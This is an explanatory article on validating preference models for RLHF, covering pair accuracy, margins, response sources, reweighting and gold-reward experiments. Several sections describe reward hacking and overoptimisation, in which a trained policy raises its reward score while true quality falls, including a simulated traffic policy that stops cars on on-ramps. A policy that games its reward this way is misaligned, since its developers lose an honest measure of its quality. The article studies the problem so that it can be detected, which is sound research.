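# Choosing comparison pairs for validating a preference model

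## Preference models and how they are validated

A preference model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Most papers call it a reward model.

Preference models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model to give responses that people like. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often train on the result of the check. Preference models are used for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply has the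 right tone. Comparisons suit that kind of judgement because a rater can often tell which of two answers is more helpful without being able to write the ideal one (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

Suppose someone asks a language model, "How long should I boil an egg if I want a runny yolk?" Here are three possible responses:

- The full answer: "Six minutes once the water boils, then straight into cold water so it stops cooking."
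- The short answer: "Six minutes."
- The wrong answer: "About ten minutes should do it."

Ten minutes gives a set yolk, so most cooks would rank the three responses in the order listed. A comparison pair consists of the prompt, any two of these responses, and a label marking the better one as chosen and the worse one as rejected.

### From comparisons to scores

To build a preference model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number, the score. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge picks response y₁ over response y₂ for prompt x, where r is the score:

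$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, that means minimising the loss

$$L = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

averaged over all the training pairs.

Suppose the model gives the full answer a score of 2.0 and the wrong answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, of choosing the full answer, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Pairs scored in the wrong order therefore produce the largest losses and the largest updates to the model's weights.

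The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would not change the result, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Every comparison in training is between responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. A response about eggs that scores 2.0 isn't necessarily better than a response about tax law that scores 1.0.

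One prompt can supply many pairs. Lambert writes that OpenAI's InstructGPT project asked people to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share a response, and the project had to treat each prompt's pairs as a group to stop the preference model from overfitting.

### Uses of a preference model

The policy is the language model that a preference model helps to train or steer. The simplest way to steer it is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the winning responses, the method is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that rejection sampling typically uses batches of 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

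Reinforcement learning uses the scores more intensively. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the best-known algorithm of this kind for language models, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of its starting point. The loop may run for thousands of batches, which leaves many chances for the policy to reach responses that score well without being good.

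Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparison pairs without using a preference model, but a scoring model can still choose the pairs. The developers of the Japanese model LLM-jp-4 sampled several responses to each prompt and used a general language model with written grading instructions to score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. A preference model can also do this scoring.

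A preference model can also filter existing pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that a separately trained preference model disagreed with the labels on many pairs in popular DPO datasets. Dropping those pairs improved the resulting policies on almost every benchmark, for two families of base model.

Best-of-N sampling, PPO and data filtering place different requirements on a preference model. For best-of-N, the model must rank the right response first, but the order of the others doesn't matter. PPO uses every score in an update, and each score is for a response the policy has just generated. For filtering, the model must judge responses from whatever models or people produced the dataset.

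### Pair accuracy

The usual way to validate a preference model is to set aside some labelled pairs, keep them out of training, and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. That share is the pair accuracy. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, write it as

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,r(x_i, y_i^c) > r(x_i, y_i^r)\,\right]$$

where n is the number of pairs and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model that assigned scores at random would get 50%.

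Some benchmarks compare one good response with several bad ones and count a success only if the good one scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one chosen and three rejected responses for most of its prompts. A random scorer is equally likely to put any of the four on top, so the chance level is 25%. This is higher than the 12.5% expected from three independent coin flips because all three comparisons share the chosen response, and if that response happens to draw a high random score, it tends to win all three. Malik and colleagues value having a baseline below the 50% of a two-response comparison because it leaves more room between guessing and good performance, which helps most on hard material.

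Percentages from the two formats aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% on sets of four. The best results among the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested were about 70% on pairs and 49% on sets of four. These are 40% and 32% of the way from chance to a perfect score, a much smaller gap than the raw figures suggest. Zhou and Li call their four-way measure best-of-N accuracy. The name fits the task of picking a winner, but in actual best-of-N sampling there may be several good candidates or none.

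### Margin and score gap

Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, not on how far apart they are or how much better the chosen response was.

The margin of a comparison pair is the true difference in quality between its two responses. A pair is narrow if its margin is small and wide if its margin is large. The score gap is the difference between the scores that a preference model assigns to the two responses. The score gap changes from one preference model to another, while the margin stays the same.

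Suppose a trusted panel of cooks would rate the full answer 9 out of 10, the short answer 8 and the wrong answer 2, while the preference model scores them 2.0, −0.1 and 0.5.

| Pair (better response first) | Margin | Score gap | Order correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, short answer | 1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Full answer, wrong answer | 7 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Short answer, wrong answer | 6 | −0.6 | No |

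This model penalises brevity more than a spoiled egg. It would score full marks on a test set with only the first two pairs. The third pair exposes the fault even though it is a wide pair, so width alone doesn't make a pair easy for every model.

The literature uses "margin" in two senses. *DDO-RM* (2026) uses it for the score gap, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Lambert also uses it for the difference between human ratings, so a response rated 5 and another rated 2 have a margin of 3. Meta included this second kind of margin in the training loss for Llama 2, so that the preference model would score clearly different responses further apart. It removed the margin from the loss for Llama 3 after the team saw diminishing returns.

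The size of a score gap can matter even when the correct order is clear. One task in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues uses prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where "red" and "green" are equally good answers and should score the same. If a preference model scores "red" far above "green", the difference is arbitrary, and a policy trained on those scores may learn to answer "red" every time. Part of the model's grade on this task therefore depends on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among its scores for right ones.

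Nobody observes a margin directly, but where people have rated each item separately, the difference between two items' average ratings can stand in for it. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, did this for recorded speech, pairing clips that listeners had already rated for sound quality. Every model they tested struggled when the two ratings nearly matched and did very well when they were far apart. Where only comparisons exist, there is less basis for estimating a margin. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether there is then any meaningful true number behind the choices, beyond the order they imply. That doubt is reasonable, so a margin is safest to read as a rough size unless a study has an independent measure of quality.

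Even a rough rating of how strongly people prefer one response affects which pairs are used in a test. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses and said whether the better one was "much" or "slightly" better. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first said "much", against 58.6% for "slightly". The second figure rests on only 29 judgements, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it led the team to test models only on the "much better" pairs. Those pairs have cleaner labels, but the test shows little about how models handle close calls.

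### Where the responses come from

Two pairs with the same margin can still differ in their response source, the person or model that wrote the responses.

A comparison pair is on-policy if the policy being trained wrote both answers, and off-policy if they came from another source, such as a larger model from another company or a human editor. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) uses both kinds for the same prompts, with on-policy pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model about to be trained, and off-policy pairs from Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because a preference model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures accuracy on each separately.

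A pair doesn't stay on-policy, either. After some rounds of PPO, the policy may always mention the cold water and never write "Six minutes." again, so a pair containing that response no longer reflects what the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that collecting new responses and human labels would solve the problem but is slow and expensive.

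The error that makes the rejected response worse can be natural or induced. If a model asked about runny yolks answers "About ten minutes", that is a natural error. An induced error is one that somebody produces on purpose. For example, an editor can change "six" to "ten" in the full answer, or a developer can instruct a model to slip in a subtle mistake, which is how Malik and colleagues obtained some of their factual errors. They also had a language model alter prompts slightly and used the answers to the altered prompts as rejected responses. If the egg prompt were changed to ask about firm yolks, a good answer to the new prompt would be wrong for the original. *LongRM* (2025) instead degrades the input, adding thousands of irrelevant tokens or cutting off part of the context before the model answers.

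Induced errors are easy to produce, and the builder of the test knows where each one is. Changing one word also holds style and length fixed, so a preference model can't get the pair right by favouring the longer response. *RightDiff* (2026) describes a benchmark, RM-Bench, that goes further and pairs a weaker but more polished response with a stronger one containing a planted error. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes on its own. A preference model could reliably detect a single wrong word in an otherwise careful answer and still miss the vaguer faults in real answers.

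### Two models that change places

All these choices affect one percentage, and they can determine which of two models looks better. As an example, we can compare two invented preference models on narrow and wide pairs.

| | Narrow pairs | Wide pairs | Set with 80% wide pairs | Set with 80% narrow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| Model B | 62% | 97% | 90% | 69% |

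Model B wins by 90 to 86 on the mostly wide set, but model A wins by 74 to 69 on the mostly narrow set, even though the models are the same and every label is correct. The models tie when wide pairs make up about 53% of the set, so a benchmark builder who hadn't considered margins could accidentally change which model wins. Changing the response source or the balance of natural and induced errors could cause a similar reversal if the models' strengths differed in those respects.

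The intended use could settle whether model A or model B is the better choice. Model B may do better at filtering plainly bad responses out of a mixed dataset, where many pairs differ widely in quality. Choosing among sixteen decent answers from one competent policy favours model A, because most of those answers are close in quality. Averaging the results over both sets of pairs wouldn't settle the choice, because the average only reflects another mixture of close and widely separated pairs.

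There is some evidence that this kind of matching matters outside invented examples. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a general benchmark predicted which preference model would train the better policy much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in that training. Malik and colleagues, who created the benchmark, likewise warn developers who use PPO to interpret benchmark scores in light of their own training setup. A developer therefore has to decide which pairs suit the preference model's purpose before measuring its accuracy.

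## What accuracy on a set of pairs measures

The ranking of models A and B reversed between the two test sets because pair accuracy is an average over pairs, and the sets contain different pairs. Writing out the average shows how far a result on one set applies to another.

Let V stand for the process behind a validation set: the prompts, the models that write the responses, and whatever rule the builder uses to keep some pairs and drop others. The accuracy of a preference model on V is

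$$\text{acc}_V(r) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^c,\,y^r)\sim V}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x,y^c) > r(x,y^r)\,\big]\Big]$$

where the E means an average over all the pairs that V could produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy in this way, with the pair distribution as part of the definition. A finite validation set gives an estimate of this number. Labelling a hundred times as many pairs makes the estimate ten times as precise, but it remains an estimate of accuracy on V. If the developer cares about a different distribution T, such as pairs of responses from the policy in training, more pairs from V won't help.

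The choice of training pairs also affects accuracy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) trained preference models on pairs that compared the best of four responses with a random one. Test accuracy changed when the researchers changed the distribution they drew responses from, and they recommend choosing a distribution that suits the comparisons that matter in the target test.

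### Accuracy at a given margin

A simple model of scoring errors shows how much the margin matters. Suppose that a preference model's score equals the response's true quality plus a random error. The error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and it is independent for each response. For a pair with margin D, the score gap is then D plus the difference between two independent errors. That difference is also normal, with standard deviation s√2. The model orders the pair correctly when the gap is positive, which happens with probability

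$$\text{accuracy at margin } D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With s = 1, the model gets about 56% of pairs right at a margin of 0.2 and about 92% at a margin of 2.

Annotators also make most of their mistakes on narrow pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, an annotator picks the better response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/β)), where D is the margin and a larger β means noisier labels. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.5 when they simulated annotators in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. At that setting, 60% of labels are correct at a margin of 0.2 and 98% at a margin of 2.

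The preference model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the model's true accuracy, ℓ is the share of correct labels, and the two make their errors independently, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a\ell + (1-a)(1-\ell) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(\ell-\tfrac12\right)$$

Measured accuracy is therefore about 51% on the small-margin pairs and 91% on the large-margin pairs. Label noise removes four-fifths of the model's advantage over random guessing on the small-margin pairs and almost none of it on the large-margin pairs.

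This affects how well a test can distinguish two models. The table compares a model with s = 1 to a better one with s = 0.5. The last column gives the number of pairs per model at which the difference in measured accuracy equals two standard errors, if each model is tested on a separate sample.

| Margin | Correct labels | Measured accuracy, s = 1 | Measured accuracy, s = 0.5 | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
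| 0.2 | 60% | 51% | 52% | about 17,000 |
| 1 | 88% | 70% | 82% | about 95 |
| 2 | 98% | 91% | 98% | about 80 |
| 4 | almost 100% | 99.7% | almost 100% | about 2,200 |

Label errors cause most of the trouble with the narrowest pairs. With perfect labels, about 640 of these pairs would distinguish the two models as well as 17,000 do with the actual labels. At a margin of 4, the labels are reliable, but both models get nearly every pair right. These figures apply to models that differ only in the size of their random errors. A systematic fault, like the bias against brevity in the egg example, can show up clearly on wide pairs.

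### From accuracy to overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when training against a preference model keeps raising scores while true quality lags behind or falls. Part of this is unavoidable if scores contain random error, because choosing high-scoring responses favours those the model happened to overrate as well as good ones. This is called the regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

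Wen and colleagues worked out how this effect relates to accuracy. They kept the assumption of independent normal errors and also assumed that true quality is normally distributed across responses. Let d be the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. If the average score and average true quality both start at zero, a policy that reaches an average score of c has an average true quality of d × c, so d is the fraction of the gain in score that is a gain in true quality.

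They expressed accuracy as an integral, judged it too complex to solve analytically, and plotted the relationship numerically. In fact it has a short closed form:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

The proof is geometric. For a random pair, u is the difference in true quality divided by its standard deviation, and v is the difference in errors divided by its standard deviation. Both are standard normal and they are independent, so the point (u, v) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

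The difference in quality has the sign of u. The score gap has the sign of σu + sv, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. These signs disagree inside two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(s/σ). Together the wedges cover a fraction arctan(s/σ)/π of the circle, which is the model's error rate. Subtracting it from 1 and rewriting s/σ in terms of d gives the formula. When s equals σ, d is 0.5 and each wedge spans 45 degrees, so the accuracy is 75%. The integral gives the same value.

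Solving for d gives d = sin²(π(accuracy − ½)). An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d of about 0.10, 70% to 0.35, 80% to 0.65 and 90% to 0.90. On these assumptions, a policy trained against a model with 70% accuracy would keep about a third of its apparent gain.

The formula holds for pairs drawn at random from the same population of responses, but most benchmarks contain selected pairs. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the model with s = 1 has a d of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75% on random pairs. With perfect labels, testing it only at a margin of 0.2 would give an accuracy of 56% and an inferred d of 0.03, while testing it only at a margin of 2 would give 92% and 0.94. Noisy labels also distort the inference. With β at 0.5, even a perfect model would agree with only about 83% of the labels on random pairs, and its inferred d would be roughly three-quarters.

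The assumptions about errors also fail in practice, because the errors on two responses to the same prompt are often correlated. An error that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the score gap. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that such an error also leaves the best policy unchanged under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Errors from shared wording partly cancel. If the errors on two responses have a correlation of 0.9, the model with s = 1 gets 67% of pairs right at a margin of 0.2, up from 56% with independent errors. A pair made by changing one word can therefore be easier to rank than a pair of separately written answers with the same margin.

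Real preference models also have consistent biases. If a model overrates the worse response by a fixed amount b, accuracy at margin D becomes Φ((D − b)/(s√2)). When b exceeds D, accuracy falls below 50%, which random error alone could not cause.

The population of responses also changes during training. Under the formula, true quality can rise more slowly than the score, but it can never fall while the score rises. In the simulations by Wen and colleagues, true quality did fall as the score rose for some preference models but not for others of similar accuracy. They attribute this to Goodhart effects beyond the regressional one. The formula helps show how random error alone behaves, but it is a poor way to forecast the result of a real training run.

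### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the true quality lost by optimising against the preference model instead of the true reward. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose subtitle gives the conclusion: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". In the paper's setting, the error is an average over some distribution of data, and the optimised policy can produce a different distribution.

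A preference model can rank almost all random pairs correctly and still select bad responses. Suppose 0.1% of the responses a policy writes to a prompt are worthless, but the preference model gives them a score of 1. It scores every other response correctly, always below 1. Worthless responses appear in only 0.2% of random pairs, so pair accuracy is at least 99.8%. But best-of-16 sampling selects one 1.6% of the time, best-of-1,000 selects one 63% of the time, and reinforcement learning could train the policy to write nothing else.

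Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved results of this kind for choosing among sampled responses. They fix a prompt, a base policy that writes the responses, and a preference model whose mean squared error over those responses is ε². They then compare the outcome with some better policy π*. The result depends on a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

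C is large when the better policy favours responses that the base policy rarely produces. For any selection method and any C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a true reward and a preference model with the stated error for which regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). If the typical error ε is 0.1 and C is 100, this lower bound is 0.25.

For best-of-N, their upper bound on regret has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to C/N, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The other grows as √(Nε²), because a larger sample is also more likely to include a response that the model badly overrates. They show that regret does grow this way in some cases, so sampling more can eventually make the chosen response worse. In the example with the worthless response, ε² is 0.001, and the growing part reaches 1 at N = 1,000.

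These worst-case results show that a preference model with low average error can lead to high regret, but not how often real ones do. Huang and colleagues also say that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a model's faults, which would make their bounds conservative. Regret also depends on the optimiser. They designed a selection method that is more cautious about responses the base policy rarely produces, and its regret matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. Best-of-N can't always achieve this, even with the best N.

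*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same failure in a simulated traffic system. The proxy reward correlated with the true reward under ordinary driving, but optimising it produced a policy under which cars stopped indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, and the correlation no longer held there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same framework, in which reward hacking means that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

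Lee and colleagues show that a small error in the differences between responses to the same prompt still limits regret, by an amount that depends on how well the data cover the right responses. A validation report that gives only an accuracy figure leaves out the coverage information that this guarantee depends on.

### Equal accuracy, different training speed

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their direction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows why in terms of reward variance, which is the variance of the preference model's scores over responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses.

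In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the response more likely. Policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO, changes that number in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)$$

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If every likely response scores close to the average, the policy hardly moves.

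Suppose the policy gives the three egg answers with equal probability. One preference model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy on these pairs. The differences from the average score are 40 times smaller under the first model, and so is the initial policy gradient.

Multiplying all the scores by 40 would fix this toy case. In practice, training estimates the push from a sample of responses, and multiplication enlarges the noise in the estimate along with the signal. Putting two models on a common scale doesn't remove the problem either, because a model may give widely different scores to responses in general and still give nearly equal scores to the ones this policy writes.

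The paper's first theorem applies to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, when they are trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so the minimum time grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

Two further theorems assume the simple policy with one number per response. The first shows that for any distribution of pairs and almost any two accuracy levels, there are two preference models with those accuracies such that training is arbitrarily slow with one and fast with the other. The slow one may even have perfect accuracy. The second shows that which preference model is better for training can depend on the starting policy. In its construction, each of two preference models gives a high score to a single excellent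 response and the same low score to everything else. A policy learns quickly from a model if it already produces that model's high-scoring response fairly often, and very slowly if it almost never does.

The researchers tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another preference model as the gold reward, which the simulation treats as the truth. They trained five preference models with reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and accuracies between 59% and 66% on the policy's own responses. They also compressed the gold reward to a variance of only 0.11 while keeping its ordering, and therefore its perfect accuracy. True reward rose much more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones.

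The gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't good evidence that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

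Results were similar with publicly available preference models. For every starting policy, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate, and true reward didn't rise correspondingly. The model that produced the most true reward depended on the starting policy.

These results concern how fast a policy improves early in training. If training goes on long enough, an imperfect model's errors begin to dominate, and true reward may level off or fall. More accurate models also tended to reach a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting policy. For best-of-N sampling, the paper proves that a model with perfect accuracy on every possible distribution of pairs is always optimal, because the method uses only the order of the scores. Reward variance is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy for a model that will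 train a policy, but it matters much less for one that will only select the best of several responses.

### Reweighting a set of pairs

If the available pairs come from V and the developer cares about T, it may be possible to correct for the difference without collecting new labels. Accuracy on T adds up the correctly ordered pairs, each counted by its probability under T. Multiplying and dividing by the probability under V leaves the total unchanged:

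$$\text{acc}_T(r) = \mathbb{E}_{V}\Big[w\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x,y^c) > r(x,y^r)\,\big]\Big], \qquad w = \frac{T(x,y^c,y^r)}{V(x,y^c,y^r)}$$

Each pair gets more weight if pairs like it are more common in the target than in the validation set. The same weighting works when a tester has deliberately picked some kinds of pair more often than others, as in active testing.

When the difference lies in the policy that wrote the responses, the weights come from the language models themselves. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the formula for a dataset written by the starting policy π₁ and a target written by a later policy πᵢ:

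$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^r\mid x)}$$

The prompts and the annotators' behaviour are the same in both cases, so they cancel. The paper uses these weights to retrain the preference model as the policy changes, and they would work equally well for validation. Each weight is the product of two ratios, so the weights quickly become uneven. If the later policy is three times as likely as the earlier one to write one response and four times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of 12.

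Uneven weights make the result less precise. Let each pair's outcome be independent with the same variance v. The weighted accuracy then has a variance of v × Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average over n pairs has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

Suppose a validation set has 90 wide pairs and 10 narrow ones, but 18% of the pairs in the intended use are wide and 82% are narrow. Each wide pair gets a weight of 0.18/0.90 = 0.2, and each narrow one a weight of 0.82/0.10 = 8.2. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 676, so the effective sample size is 10,000/676, or about 15 pairs.

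Without weights, the invented models A and B have expected accuracies of 88% and 93.5% on the set. With weights, the figures are 73.6% and 68.3%, which puts A ahead, the correct order for this use. But the standard error of each weighted figure is about 12 points, so a single test could easily put B ahead. Adding more wide pairs wouldn't help, because even a million of them would leave the effective sample size just under 15. Adding ten more narrow pairs would double it to about 29.

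A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. In this example, taking the square root of the weights raises the effective sample size to about 47 and lowers the narrow pairs' share of the total weight from 82% to 42%. Expected accuracy becomes 81.7% for A and 82.4% for B, so the flattened test favours the wrong model on average.

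The formula for effective sample size also assumes independent pairs. Pairs that share a prompt or a response provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction for training data, where some errors shrink only with more prompts, not with more responses per prompt.

Reweighting fails altogether if the validation set lacks a kind of pair that the target contains. If the set has no narrow pairs, for example, there are none to give a larger weight to. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that language models assign some probability to every possible response, so the ratio between two policies is always defined. But a response with a probability of one in a billion will still be missing from a set of a few thousand pairs. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement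 Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes a similar limit on choosing which data to label. If the pool leaves out a feature that the best policy uses, no labelling strategy can recover it.

The existing pairs can then give only a range for the model's accuracy on the whole target. If they cover 70% of the target and the model gets 90% of that part right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how it does on the untested 30%.

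## Experiments with a simulated true reward

The calculations above assumed that every response has a known true quality. Researchers can satisfy this assumption in an experiment by using a second preference model's scores as the gold reward, as in the Pythia experiment. They can then compute the margin of any pair and measure the regret of a policy trained against an imperfect preference model.

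### The gold-reward method

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers because human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller preference models, called proxies, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

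The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted it well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting one. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that rate, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The team chose this curve after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

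Researchers still use the method. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings over whole training runs and finds that they rise early and fall late in training. Reporting only each run's best checkpoint would hide the later decline.

The evidence is mixed on whether a proxy's validation loss predicts gold reward under optimisation. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss would stand up to optimisation equally well, whatever combination of model size and training data had produced that loss. They found some weak evidence for this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found evidence against it when they rebuilt the set-up with open models. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed. Slight differences in validation loss didn't predict which proxies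 would cause overoptimisation. Under best-of-N, the proxy with the highest loss caused none, while others with lower losses did.

Both findings can be right. The first team's proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and loss can be used to rank models that differ that much. The five proxies trained by Coste and colleagues were nearly identical, so there was little difference to measure. Five models are a small sample, but developers often have to choose between candidates that differ only a little.

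### Ten preference models, ninety combinations

Wen and colleagues used the method to study pair accuracy. They trained ten preference models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 pairs, reversing a different share of the labels before each run. Any label reversed in one training set was also reversed in every set with a larger share of reversals, so a set with 5% of its labels reversed and another with 15% reversed would disagree on 10% of the pairs.

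Each of the ten models then served as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies. This gave 90 combinations of gold model and proxy from only ten optimised policies, because any of the ten models can score any policy's responses.

A proxy's accuracy was the share of pairs that it ordered in the same way as the gold model. The first set of pairs came from RewardBench, the 2024 predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, which has 2,733 distinct prompts. The team used the same prompts for optimisation, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without any penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They measured the outcome as

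$$\frac{J^*(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

where J* is a policy's average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies optimised against the proxy and against the gold model. If the starting policy earns 1.0, the gold-optimised policy 3.0 and the proxy-optimised policy 2.5, the result is 0.75. The paper calls this a measure of regret, although a higher value is better. Regret in the usual sense is the missing quarter. A positive correlation with accuracy is therefore the result a developer would hope for.

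The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. The researchers also tested how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate proxy. They scored that proxy's policy 1 if it ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averaged the scores over the gold models. The averages were 0.633 for best-of-N and 0.517 for PPO. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would average about 0.31, so choosing by accuracy helped, but it often failed to identify the best proxy.

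Accuracy can't predict regret better partly because of the experiment's design. Two models agree equally often whichever of them is gold, so the 90 combinations contain at most 45 distinct accuracies. Regret does depend on which model is gold, and accuracy can't predict how it changes when the two are swapped. Gold reward hardly fell as N increased in best-of-N sampling when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for almost every proxy when the gold model was trained on 15% flipped labels.

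An appendix repeats the PPO test with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well accuracy predicts the overall order of the proxies, was 0.484 with no penalty, 0.501 with a small one, 0.669 at a setting of 0.05 and 0.627 at 0.10. The team attributes the increase to the penalty keeping PPO closer to the starting policy and making it more predictable. But accuracy became worse at picking the best proxy, with its score falling from 0.516 to 0.375 over the same settings.

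The figure for no penalty differs by 0.13 from the 0.610 in the main experiment, which used the same preference models and also had no penalty. The two appear to be versions of the same experiment, so smaller differences between PPO correlations may not be meaningful.

### Where the pairs sit on the quality scale

To study the effect of response quality, the team collected many responses to each prompt, sorted them by gold reward and divided them into bins. They built test sets in which every chosen response came from one bin and every rejected response from another. For each combination of bins, they drew 64 test sets and averaged the correlation between accuracy and regret.

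The most predictive test sets for best-of-N paired middle-ranked chosen responses with low-ranked rejected ones, while those for PPO paired high-ranked chosen responses with middle-ranked rejected ones. Neither paired the top of the range with the bottom. This fits the earlier calculation, in which pairs with very wide margins separated models poorly. The best pairs for the two methods differed mainly in their position on the quality scale, which a margin alone doesn't capture.

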